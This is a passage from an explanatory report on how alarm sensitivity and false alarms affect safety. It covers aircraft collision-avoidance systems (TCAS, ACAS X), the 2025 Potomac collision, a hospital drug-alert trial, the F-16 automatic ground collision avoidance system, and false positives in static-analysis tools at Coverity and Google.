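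The first version was safer than TCAS but would have been hard for pilots to accept. It reversed its instructions, for example from climb to descend, nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds. It also told crews to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54% more often than TCAS did. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more instructions to climb or descend.

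The team raised the penalty for a reversal and ruled out a second one by making its penalty infinite. They also raised the penalty for any alert and added one that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one the advisory called for. ACAS X then replaced many orders to climb or descend with orders to level off or hold a vertical speed. It also stopped alerting when two level aircraft were 500 feet apart vertically, a situation in which TCAS always alerts if they are close enough horizontally.

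The team measured safety by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

| Near collisions, as a share of those without any system | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by following the system's own instructions | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Not prevented by the system | 1.90% | 0.67% |
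| Total as published | 3.60% | 1.48% |

The total risk was thus 59% lower than with TCAS. Orders to climb or descend fell by 28%, and altitude crossings by 53%.

The paper gives two figures for the same measure, the fall in all alerts, and does not explain the difference. The abstract and summary table give 59%, while the text comparing the nine versions gives 50% for the last one. The breakdown by operator favours 59%, because alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets, and the overall figure must lie between the highest and lowest of these. Some other results also differ slightly between the text and the table, so they may come from different runs. It is fair to say that alerts fell by more than half.

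The replayed encounters were ones in which TCAS had issued an advisory, so the test can show which TCAS alerts disappear but not how often ACAS X would alert when TCAS would not. It therefore probably overstates the reduction in alerts somewhat. Later FAA studies cited by the NTSB found 65% fewer alerts but only a 20% gain in safety, a third of the earlier figure. That is still an improvement, and it came with no increase in nuisance alerts. Researchers have also formally verified parts of the design.

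The risk ratios also assume that pilots respond in the standard way. Suppose instead that crews ignore 11% of advisories, as the pilot survey suggests, and that an ignored advisory gives no protection. By the bypass formula from the section on industrial plants, the risk ratio is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.036, or about 14%, with TCAS and about 12% with ACAS X, so most of the advantage of the better software disappears. If fewer nuisance alerts led crews to ignore only 5% of advisories, the ratio with ACAS X would fall to about 6%, a much larger gain than the software achieves by itself. These figures are pessimistic, because crews may mostly ignore advisories that really are needless, as US controllers seem to have done with their conflict alerts.

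Standards bodies completed the ACAS X standard for airliners in 2018, but no airliner uses it. The European regulator did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they could not certify in Europe. The FAA has stopped approving new TCAS designs, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch.

### The collision over the Potomac

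On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

The jet carried TCAS II, but the collision happened at about 300 feet, and on descent TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories below 900 feet. At a typical descent rate of 760 feet a minute, the crew had probably been without that protection for about 47 seconds. They did get a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before the impact. The spoken alert, "Traffic, Traffic", did not include the helicopter's position, so they had to look at the display and then search outside, at night, while lining up with the runway. They were also trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

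The designers set the inhibits to prevent nuisance alerts, because with the technology of the time, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off would trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these alerts, but nobody adjusted the inhibits. The FAA's inhibit on Guam also stayed in place after the reason for it had weakened.

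Controllers had their own warning, a conflict alert on the radar display. According to the investigators' preliminary report, it was audible in the background 20 seconds before the collision, when the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. The crew said they could and asked to keep clear by sight, and the controller agreed. The NTSB's final report lists the tower's failure to give safety alerts to either crew among the causes. It attributes this failure to the heavy workload of one controller handling both helicopters and airliners, and to the tower team's loss of situational awareness.

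The NTSB also recommended that the FAA change the conflict alert to better reflect the severity of a developing conflict, then train controllers to use it. When the alert is much the same for a routine close pass and an imminent collision, the controller has to work out which it is. Helicopters regularly passed close to airliners under visual separation near this airport, so the controller probably had many routine passes to discount. The study of 495 alerts at US centres found no cry-wolf effect, but it covered a different kind of airspace, where fewer aircraft are close together by design.

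Nuisance alerts played a small part in the collision. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, its failure to act on evidence of the danger, and an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots to keep apart by sight. The helicopter crew also failed to keep clear of the jet and flew above the route's maximum height, partly because the army had not made pilots aware of the errors in their altimeters. The NTSB listed the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

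### Whether to lower the inhibits

The NTSB simulated the accident with a version of ACAS X modified to alert at lower heights. In the simulation, the jet's crew would have received an instruction to avoid the helicopter, and the risk of a collision fell by more than 90%. The NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate lowering the height below which ACAS X suppresses alerts and, if this proves safe, require airlines to refit their aircraft. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing ones that must now carry TCAS.

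A simulation of one known collision can show that an alert would have come in time, but not how many needless alerts the same setting would produce on other flights. Suppose that lowering the inhibit altitudes caused one needless order to climb in every 10,000 landings. With about ten million airline landings a year in the US, pilots would abandon a thousand of them, each time at a small risk, to prevent a kind of collision that happens very rarely. The change could still be worthwhile because a collision kills so many people, but that depends on the nuisance rate, which is only assumed here.

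In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (2026), NASA researchers Rorie and Sadler held five online sessions of about four hours each, in which they showed 12 airline and business jet pilots 11 scenarios and asked for their opinions. Some scenarios used the current inhibits, while others used proposed ones that would allow resolution advisories down to 500 feet on approach and from 400 feet on departure. In one scenario with the proposed limits, an aircraft descending to land received a traffic advisory and then, at about 600 feet and 15 seconds before the collision, an order to climb.

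All 12 pilots said that the inhibits should change and that they would have followed the advisories shown. They rated the workload on approach about 7% to 8% higher with the proposed limits, but did not regard this as a major concern if the threat was real. They worried most about nuisance alerts, which they thought would add work and reduce trust in the system over time. They said that losing that trust would be "a disaster".

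Of the 11 pilots who suggested a height below which advisories should be inhibited on approach, seven chose 500 feet, two chose 300, one chose 800 and one wanted no limit. A 500-foot limit might not have helped the crew in Washington. An aircraft descending at 760 feet a minute is at about 490 feet 15 seconds before a collision at 300 feet, so an advisory due at that moment would be inhibited. An earlier advisory might have reached the crew, but only a lower limit would give a comfortable margin.

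The pilots also criticised TCAS for not clearly showing when it can no longer issue resolution advisories. If a resolution advisory is already active when the aircraft descends past the limit, it disappears, and because pilots learn not to manoeuvre on traffic advisories, they may take this to mean that the danger has passed. The pilots recommended letting an active resolution advisory continue below the limit. That would cover encounters in which the danger was already evident higher up, and should add fewer nuisance alerts than lowering the limit for every encounter.

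Rorie and Sadler list serious limits to their study. They presented the sessions as a response to the Washington crash, which made the pilots especially aware of the benefits of low alerts. They recruited whoever was readily available, and the pilots only said what they would do in simplified scenarios that did not run the real ACAS X software. Most importantly, every scenario involved a genuine threat, so the pilots never experienced the nuisance alerts they feared. Their unanimous promise to follow the advisories is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave after several needless ones.

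Rorie and Sadler presented the results on 27 March 2026 to a group advising RTCA, the US body that writes the standards for these systems. The group had not yet decided whether to recommend lower limits. The pilots asked for computer studies of how many extra alerts lower limits would cause. If the group does recommend them, Rorie and Sadler propose testing them with pilots in a simulator.

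## When does a more sensitive alarm make people less safe?

Lowering an alarm's threshold makes people less safe when their response to true alarms falls by a larger proportion than the detector's hit rate rises. The hit rate often has little room to rise, so a modest fall in response can cancel the gain. Response tends to fall that far when few alarms are true and people can't check them or don't have time to. When checking is quick and people have time, response usually holds and the lower threshold is safer. In this section, "sensitive" means a low threshold and "strict" means a high one.

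### The person and the alarm as one detector

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the operator and the alarm as a single detection system. Both judge the same process from imperfect, partly overlapping evidence. Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best threshold for the pair, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload could bring large gains in performance.

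A much simpler model is enough to show why. Suppose the operator has no information except the alarm. The operator then catches a hazard only if the detector sounds and the operator responds:

Share of hazards caught = h × r

Here h is the hit rate, as before, and r is the chance that the operator responds to a true alarm. The alarm's threshold affects h directly and affects r through the number of false alarms the operator has had.

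Suppose a hazard is present in 100 of 10,000 checks (1%), and the detector's two bell-shaped curves are equally wide and three standard deviations apart. The table gives the results for three thresholds under two assumptions about how people respond.

| Per 10,000 checks | Strict | Middle | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that set off the alarm | 80 | 90 | 99 |
| False alarms | 153 | 424 | 2,478 |
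| Share of alarms that are true | 34% | 18% | 4% |
| Hazards caught if people answer every alarm | 80 | 90 | 99 |
| Hazards caught if people answer the same share of alarms as are true | 27 | 16 | 4 |

With the same detector, the sensitive setting is the safest if people answer every alarm, but by far the worst if they match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, as most students did in the early laboratory work.

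*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that the base-rate problem applies to collision warnings in cars. Because collisions are rare, even a good detector will mostly warn when no collision is coming, and drivers dislike false warnings. Designers should therefore choose the alarm threshold partly by the chance that an alarm is true, since drivers learn that chance from experience.

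### How much response a lower threshold can lose

Lowering the threshold leaves people less safe if

response at the lower threshold ÷ response at the higher one < hit rate at the higher threshold ÷ hit rate at the lower one

The hit rate is 80% at the strict setting and 99% at the sensitive one, a ratio of 0.81. The sensitive setting is therefore worse if the share of alarms that operators answer falls by more than about a fifth. If they answer 90% of alarms at the strict setting, they have to answer at least 73% at the sensitive one for it to be as safe. Under probability matching, the share they answer falls by almost nine-tenths.

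When a detector already catches most hazards, an even smaller drop in response can cancel the benefit of greater sensitivity. Raising detection from 90% to 99% makes people safer only if response falls by less than 9%, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% does so only if response falls by less than 1%.

The extra alarms are also much less likely to be true than the average alarm. Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds 10 hits and 271 false alarms, so about 1 in 28 of the new alarms is true. Moving from the middle setting to the sensitive one adds 9 hits and about 2,050 false alarms, so about 1 in 230 is true. If all the alarms sound alike, an operator can't tell these from the stronger ones and will ignore some of the stronger ones too.

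Raising the threshold does not solve probability matching. At the best setting for people who match, this detector would detect fewer than 60 of the 100 hazards, and people would respond to only about 40. They would respond to twice as many if they answered every alarm at the strict setting.

Some people instead answer every alarm or none, depending on whether enough of them seem to be true. For someone who stops answering when fewer than 10% are true, the middle setting is best, catching 90 hazards, while the sensitive setting catches none. A designer could lower the alarm threshold several times without any sign of trouble, then find that the next reduction makes people stop answering nearly all alarms.

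### Which response curve the evidence supports

Response rates fall steeply when people can't check an alarm. In the chemical plant experiment without checks, Manzey and colleagues found that many participants ignored nearly all alarms when half or fewer were true. Those who still answered some alarms responded more often than matching predicts, to 47% of alarms when 30% were true and to 20% when 10% were true. The matching row in the table may be a little too low for people who keep responding and too high for those who give up.

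Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested the model's main prediction in the same simulated plant. Students again had no way to check the alarms, and 30% of the containers were faulty. With a sensitive alarm, 43% of alarms were true, compared with 69% with a strict one. These settings imply that the sensitive alarm detected about 29 of every 30 faulty containers and the strict alarm about 22. Students with the sensitive alarm had to answer more than about 76% of its alarms to do better than students who answered every alarm from the strict one.

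Most of them responded to too few alarms. The students with the strict alarm acted on every alarm and missed the fewest faulty containers of any group, even though their detector missed the most. Of the 14 other students who used a version with three levels of alert, ten ignored nearly all of the lowest-level alerts, which were correct 18% of the time, so they gained little from the extra faults those alerts detected.

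The experiment strongly supports the break-even condition, but its design favoured that result. It included only 59 students in four groups, and a missed container lost them no more points than a needless repair. Ignoring a doubtful alarm was therefore sensible for them, but it would not be for someone guarding against an explosion.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, asked student pilots to keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. Each run lasted about 14 minutes and included 80 aircraft. The alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms with a higher threshold, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms with a lower threshold, which a new group of pilots used.

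The pilots with the more sensitive alert were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes. Their signal detection sensitivity was 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for the other group. They also kept the cursor about 11% closer to its target, probably because they trusted the alert when it was silent and looked at the traffic less. In some conditions they responded about a second later, which is a mild cry-wolf effect.

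The model gives the same result for this experiment because about half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, so the lower threshold reduced the share of true alerts only from 78% to 70%, while the hit rate rose from 78% to about 91%. Even pilots whose response rate matched the share of true alerts would have caught about 64% of conflicts instead of 61%. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the improvement was so large, and each group had only 12 pilots. They warned against applying the result to systems where far fewer than half of the alerts are true.

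Their pilots could also look at the display before deciding, which matters as much as the share of true alarms. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm, the response rate stayed high even when 90% of alarms were false. When people can check, the table row that assumes they answer every alarm is close to accurate, but the checks take time.

Suppose an operator checks every alarm in the table, and each check takes eight seconds, as a quick check did in that experiment. Checking takes about half an hour per 10,000 containers at the strict setting and 5.7 hours at the sensitive one. At six containers a minute, 10,000 containers take about 28 hours to pass, so checking would use about 2% of the operator's working time at the strict setting and a fifth at the sensitive one. An operator with nothing else to do can spare a fifth, but one with two other tasks probably can't. This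 example illustrates Sorkin and Woods's advice to set the threshold according to workload.

If busy operators behave like the participants who had an extra task, they would probably check many of the strict setting's alarms, 34% of which are true, and ignore most of the sensitive setting's. Nobody in these experiments faced alarms that were true only 4% of the time, so the lower end of the curve is an extrapolation. Many real alarms are true 1% of the time or less, so applying the curve to them means extrapolating even further.

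People may also respond differently to different kinds of false alarm. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish random activations, which the driver can't explain, from unnecessary alarms, in which the software detects a danger but the driver judges the situation safe. A driver who sees what set off the alarm has less reason to think the system is broken, so unnecessary alarms might make drivers less responsive by a smaller amount than the model assumes.

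It is not settled whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Dixon and colleagues found that they do, but *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found no evidence that false alarms harmed people's performance more than misses did in simulated baggage screening with a 95% reliable aid. An aid that is right 95% of the time may make too few errors of either kind to change people's habits, so this result is weak evidence about alarms that are mostly false.

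### What false interventions add

The model so far counts only hazards caught. If the system acts by itself, r is 1 unless somebody bypasses it, and every false alarm becomes a false intervention. The sensitive setting prevents 19 more hazards than the strict one but causes about 2,325 more false interventions, or 122 for each extra hazard prevented. It is worthwhile only if a hazard does more than 122 times as much harm as a false intervention. Moving from the middle setting to the sensitive one is worthwhile only if a hazard does more than about 228 times as much harm.

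A false intervention can cause the same kind of accident that the system is meant to prevent. Needless braking can cause a rear-end crash, and restarting a plant after a spurious trip is dangerous. Suppose 1 false intervention in 1,000 causes an accident as bad as the one the system prevents. The sensitive setting then causes about 2.3 more accidents than the strict one but prevents 19 more, so it is still much safer. If the figure is 1 in 100, the sensitive setting causes about 23 more and prevents 19 more, so it is less safe.

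Bypassing reduces safety in the same way as ignoring alarms. If staff never bypass the strict system but bypass the sensitive one more than 19% of the time, the strict one prevents more hazards. Designers should therefore account for both the harm from false interventions and the time the system spends switched off. The ACAS X designers gave each alert a penalty to account for that harm, but their model could not include the time switched off.

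### The case for a low threshold

Some hazards are so harmful that people should answer even alarms that are very likely false. At the sensitive setting, where 4% of alarms are true, answering every alarm is right if a miss does more than about 25 times the harm of a needless response. A fire in a care home at night easily meets that condition. On this view, the problem is how people respond, and the designer should correct that rather than give up detections that could save lives.

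For high-risk work where operators can't check alarms and misses do far more harm than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear, binding orders to respond to every alarm, whatever the share that are true. Their example is the collision avoidance system in airliners, but European crews flew only a little over half of its advisories correctly, which shows the limit of the advice. If more than half of the alarms are true and operators can't check them, Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response, because operators would follow nearly all of them anyway. Automation removes the risk that operators will respond to fewer alarms over time, but it turns every false alarm into an unnecessary intervention.

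A low threshold is also easy to justify when each check is quick. In the example, catching each of the nine extra hazards at the sensitive setting means checking about 230 more alarms, which takes roughly half an hour at eight seconds each. That is very little time to spend preventing a fire or an explosion, but far too much for catching a faulty container of chemicals that costs little to replace.

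A lower threshold often gives an earlier warning as well, which is the advantage Jones described for drivers. The simple model leaves this out. Suppose that 70% of responses succeed at the strict setting, because the warning comes late, and 95% succeed at the sensitive one. The response rate could then fall by about 40%, instead of a fifth, before the sensitive setting became worse.

The most serious objection to filtering is that people can't respond to a suppressed alarm, whereas they sometimes act on one they usually ignore. The controller on Guam got no altitude warning for Korean Air 801 because the FAA had inhibited it. Software that removed falsely detected trains from controllers' screens on the Washington Metro could also remove a real one. Removing an alarm also removes the record of it, which might have led an engineer to a failing part.

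Both cases involved filters that removed alarms regardless of how serious they were. Raising a threshold is more limited because it removes only the weakest readings, which are the least likely to be true. In the example, moving from the sensitive setting to the middle one removes about 2,050 false alarms and loses 9 true ones. If the 9 are early readings of hazards that grow, the higher threshold may only delay those alarms. Zirk and colleagues make this point about hospital patients, whose condition often worsens over time, though some deteriorate too suddenly for a delay to be safe.

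The low threshold is safer when people respond to true alarms at more than about four-fifths of the rate they would at the strict setting, and responding to false alarms does little harm. Both are most likely when checks are quick and reliable, the operator has time for them, and nobody can easily switch the alarm off. An engineer watching a few critical alarms in a control room may have these conditions, but a nurse with several patients or someone cooking under a smoke alarm often won't.

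Designers can measure the response rate with simulated hazards that the operators don't expect. The detector's specification doesn't include this rate, and real hazards are usually too rare to measure it. To detect a fall of a fifth, from 95% to 76%, designers would need about 50 simulated hazards at each setting. Operators also need to work with each setting long enough to form habits before the test, because someone who has had the sensitive alarm for a day will probably still answer it.

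## Is it better to block the bypass or to cut the false alarms?

Cutting false alarms is usually the better policy when designers can do it, because it removes both the needless interventions and the reason for the bypass. Blocking the bypass works best for checks that are almost never wrong. In a trial in Philadelphia, a drug-order alert that doctors could hardly override changed what they prescribed, but an ethics board stopped the trial because four patients did not get drugs they needed on time. The US Air Force gave priority to avoiding needless interventions in a system that steers fighter jets away from the ground, and credits the system with saving 12 pilots.

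Supporters of blocking point out that people often respond badly to alarms they are free to ignore. Clinicians override most drug alerts, and someone who has seen only false alarms has no experience of the real hazard to guide them. If the computer had refused the order for 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, advice to ignore the alerts would have done no harm. Supporters of cutting false alarms reply that users look for other ways around a block, as American drivers did with the seat-belt interlock. A block that can't be bypassed also stops people from doing something safe whenever the alarm is false.

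### A drug order that the computer refused

Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011) describes the Philadelphia trial, which their team first published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians still prescribed them together.

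The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals to two groups. In one group, the computer would not process the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered this reason for only seven alerts. The other group kept the existing system of phone calls.

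The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have triggered an alert. The share of reordered drugs therefore fell by half, from 86.5% to 43%. Strom and Schinnar say that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the drop in the odds, which fall much more steeply than the share when most people reorder.

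The alert worked best in the first three months. Its effect then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have become used to it. Some may also have learned not to order the two drugs together, so that the later alerts came mostly from clinicians who were determined to order both.

The researchers checked every month for delayed treatment and found four cases. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others got warfarin one day and three days late. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group.

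Only 52 patients in the alert group had an order blocked, and about 1 in 13 of them had a delay. The trial was far too small to measure reliably how many bleeds the alert prevented, so nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm. Both ways round the block were available throughout, but the delays still happened. A busy doctor may take a refusal as final, or mean to phone the pharmacy later and forget.

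A milder alert avoids that danger but may change little. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), the same team tested an alert for patients prescribed warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which clinicians had to respond to before they could continue. It reduced joint prescribing no more than the ordinary commercial alert shown to a comparison group. The two trials involved different drugs, and doctors may think the painkillers more acceptable, so the strength of the block may not be the only reason the results differed.

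### Letting the aircraft fly the advisory

Designers can also make compliance the default and leave the operator free to refuse. On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can follow a resolution advisory by itself, and the pilots can disconnect it at any time.

Pilots often ignore collision-avoidance commands when they are free to. In a simulator experiment published in 1997, Pritchett and Hansman had pilots approach closely spaced parallel runways with a modified version of TCAS. The pilots did not follow its commands in 40% of approaches, and the aircraft came too close together more often in those approaches. The pilots seemed to judge the danger by different criteria from the software's. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes later experiments with airline pilots in a more realistic setting, with a controller directing a busy stream of arrivals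 into Dallas-Fort Worth. The experimenters urged the pilots to use their own best judgement, as pilots also do when deciding whether to disconnect the autopilot.

The European data suggest that an autopilot would correct nearly all of the weak responses, which made up almost a third of the total. It would be less effective against deliberate refusals, because pilots who can see the other aircraft could still disconnect it. But refusing would then require an action, whereas a pilot flying manually can refuse by doing nothing.

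### How the F-16 system waits

Air Force engineers first tried to prevent ground collisions with warnings, but pilots stopped heeding them. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog et al., 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main weakness of those systems. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner et al., 2012) explains why nuisance warnings are hard to avoid. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and pull up, and by then many pilots are about to pull up anyway. Extra training did not prevent crashes either.

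A warning is also useless to an unconscious pilot. The force of a hard turn can drain blood from the pilot's head and cause a blackout. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites research that puts total incapacitation at 28 seconds, longer than many dives last.

The Air Force's answer was the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS), which takes control for a few seconds, pulls the aircraft up and hands it back. Griffin and colleagues list its three requirements in order of precedence:

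1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Avoiding the ground ranks last among the system's requirements, so the system becomes inactive if avoiding the ground might conflict with either of the others. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies open-source software of the same kind, explains that this is because pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, and then it protects nobody. To avoid doing harm, that software also inhibits itself if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because pulling "up" might mean pulling into the ground.

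The software finds the aircraft's position on a stored terrain map and scans an area ahead, usually fan-shaped. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the ground. It then calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. If any part of that path touches the profile, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

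Unlike the older warnings, this calculation doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time, so a pilot can dive steeply at a target without setting the system off, as long as an immediate recovery would still clear the ground.

Engineers used pilots' judgement to decide how late the automatic ground collision avoidance system should act to avoid intervening unnecessarily. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, test pilots who dived towards the ground left themselves at least about 1.5 seconds before the last moment they could recover. The system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. A test pilot quoted by Aviation Today (2018) gave the same 1.5-second limit and said that if a pilot had not reacted by then, it was safe to treat the situation as an emergency. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes another way to develop the nuisance criteria,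 in which the pilot triggers an automatic recovery.

In signal detection terms, waiting moves the curves for safe and dangerous situations further apart. Five seconds before the last chance to recover, an alert pilot attacking a target and an unconscious one may be flying the same path. Half a second before, almost every alert pilot has pulled up, so an aircraft that is still diving is very probably in trouble. The F-16 can wait that long because it recovers quickly. Uber's one-second delay also gave the software time to rule out a false alarm, but it left the test car too little time to avoid the collision by braking.

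That advantage depends on the aircraft. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres a second, losing 100 metres of height every second. If we ignore the time needed to roll level and build up force, a 5 g pull-up needs about 135 metres of height and a 2 g pull-up about 510. An aircraft limited to 2 g would have to start pulling up nearly four seconds earlier, when more pilots would still be planning to recover by themselves.

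Civil autopilots generally command maneuvers of less than 2 g. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, an FAA-sponsored report, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) suggest that an automatic system for light aircraft could compensate by considering several escape routes, such as a climb straight ahead or a climbing turn to either side. The software can then wait to act until the last route is about to close. Their test aircraft had few nuisance activations in 61 flight hours, but another version for light aircraft activated needlessly on more than 30% of flights, especially near airports. LeClair and colleagues also want pilots to be able to disconnect the system at once, as F-16 pilots can override theirs.

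### The F-16 system's record

According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in testing that ended in 2010. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560, and the testers knew the recoveries were coming. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into the ground.

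One of those pilots, a trainee from abroad, blacked out over Arizona. He told NASA that he thought he was waking up in bed, then heard his instructor screaming at him to recover, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. The system had already begun to pull the aircraft up.

According to the FAA VAIL project, no F-16 fitted with the system had crashed into the ground in more than eight years. Before then, according to AFRL, such crashes accounted for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. This is strong evidence even without a comparison group, because crashes that had been common for decades stopped. But most of the figures come from organisations that built or promoted the system, and they cover saves rather than needless activations, so they can't show how often pilots override it.

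The system's priorities and design also leave gaps. It depends on GPS and the terrain map, and it does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which had destroyed an average of about one F-16 a year. In 2012, about 1,400 older F-16s worldwide had flight computers that could not run it without new hardware.

Project manager Mark Skoog said in a NASA article, cited by AOPA, that fighter pilots once resisted the technology. Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) attribute the system's success partly to close agreement between its engineers and test pilots about what it should do. Such agreement is harder to reach for a product with millions of untrained users, but those users could still supply data on when an intervention feels needless.

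### Alarms that state how likely the hazard is

If designers can't reduce false alarms, they can at least show people which alarms are more likely to be true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested a *likelihood alarm display*, which gives a graded warning instead of a single alarm. Participants kept a pointer on target while judging whether four numbers on a screen came from a "signal" or from background noise. An automated monitor could improve performance on both tasks, and the graded display helped people divide their attention between them without necessarily adding to their mental load.

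The detector from the previous section shows what grading can and can't achieve. Suppose that, instead of choosing between its three thresholds, the designer uses all of them and gives each band of readings a different alarm:

| Alarm level, per 10,000 checks | Hazards | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (above the strict threshold) | 80 | 153 | 34% |
| Caution (between strict and middle) | 10 | 271 | 4% |
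| Notice (between middle and sensitive) | 9 | 2,054 | 0.4% |

An operator who answers every warning and nothing else catches 80 hazards, the same as with the strict alarm. An operator with time to spare can also check the cautions and catch ten more. Weak readings no longer set off the same signal as strong ones, so a low threshold does less damage to trust.

But grading does not make any alarm more accurate. If people still match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, they catch about 28 hazards with the graded alarm and 27 with the strict one. In Zirk and colleagues' experiment, most people given three alert levels ignored nearly all of the lowest-level alerts. Grading is therefore most useful for operators who can check alarms and need help deciding which to check first.

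### Software that reports too many bugs

Programmers can close a warning with a click, so companies that make programming tools have had to learn how many false alarms users will put up with. *Static analysis* tools look for mistakes in code without running it. The industry calls their false alarms *false positives* and measures them as a share of all the reports a tool makes.

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) describes what Coverity learned from selling a bug-finding tool, which it began doing in 2002. When more than 30% of reports were false, people started to ignore the tool. They then dismissed real but complicated bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed to keep false positives below 20% for its established checks, and usually accepted missing some bugs to avoid more false positives. The first few reports mattered most, and if about three in a row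 were false, users tended to dismiss the tool as useless.

Coverity also found that users labelled true reports as false when they didn't understand them. It therefore gave up some kinds of analysis that found bugs it couldn't explain to users, including, for many years, checks for certain timing errors.

False positives also pile up, because programmers fix the real bugs and leave the false reports in place. *False positives over time* (Reid, 2020) attributes this point to Andy Chou, a co-founder of Coverity. Suppose a tool's first run gives 100 reports, 20 of them false, and the team fixes the 80 real bugs. If new code then adds ten reports, two of them false, the list has 30 reports, of which 22 (73%) are false, even though the tool is as accurate as before. Coverity dealt with this by storing users' verdicts on reports and reapplying them on later runs.

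*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an *effective false positive* as any report after which the programmer takes no positive action, even if the bug is real. In a company-wide drive at Google in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from one tool and filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, so most of the warnings were effective false positives.

Google now allows different rates depending on how much a report interrupts:

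| Where the report appears | Can the programmer carry on? | Effective false positives allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error, which stops the program from being built | No | None |
| Comment during code review | Yes | Less than 10% |

Programmers had ignored compiler warnings, so Google's engineers turned suitable ones into errors. Before switching on a new error, they fixed every existing case across the company's code so that old mistakes wouldn't stop anyone's work. For checks that comment on code during review, they added a "Not useful" button that sends a complaint to the team responsible for the check. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a check rises above 10%, Google switches the check off until that team improves it. In early 2018, programmers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times.

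The complaints often resulted from poorly worded messages rather than poor detection. Google received a complaint about once a week that one check was wrong, although it was right every time. Google rewrote the message to state the rule directly, and the complaints stopped.

These thresholds are rules of thumb from two companies, and neither ran an experiment to find the point at which people stop reading. Google's 10% limit was at first somewhat arbitrary, according to its article. Both limits are much stricter than the laboratory results suggest, since students still responded quickly when only 39% of warnings were true. Programmers may be less patient because investigating a report can take many minutes and ignoring one rarely has immediate consequences for them.

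### When each policy has worked

Google's compiler errors succeed as a block because Google blocks only on checks that are almost never wrong. The Philadelphia alert was similarly effective at changing what users did, but it delayed treatment for about 1 in 13 of the patients it affected. The seat-belt interlock also changed many people's behaviour, but voters had it removed.

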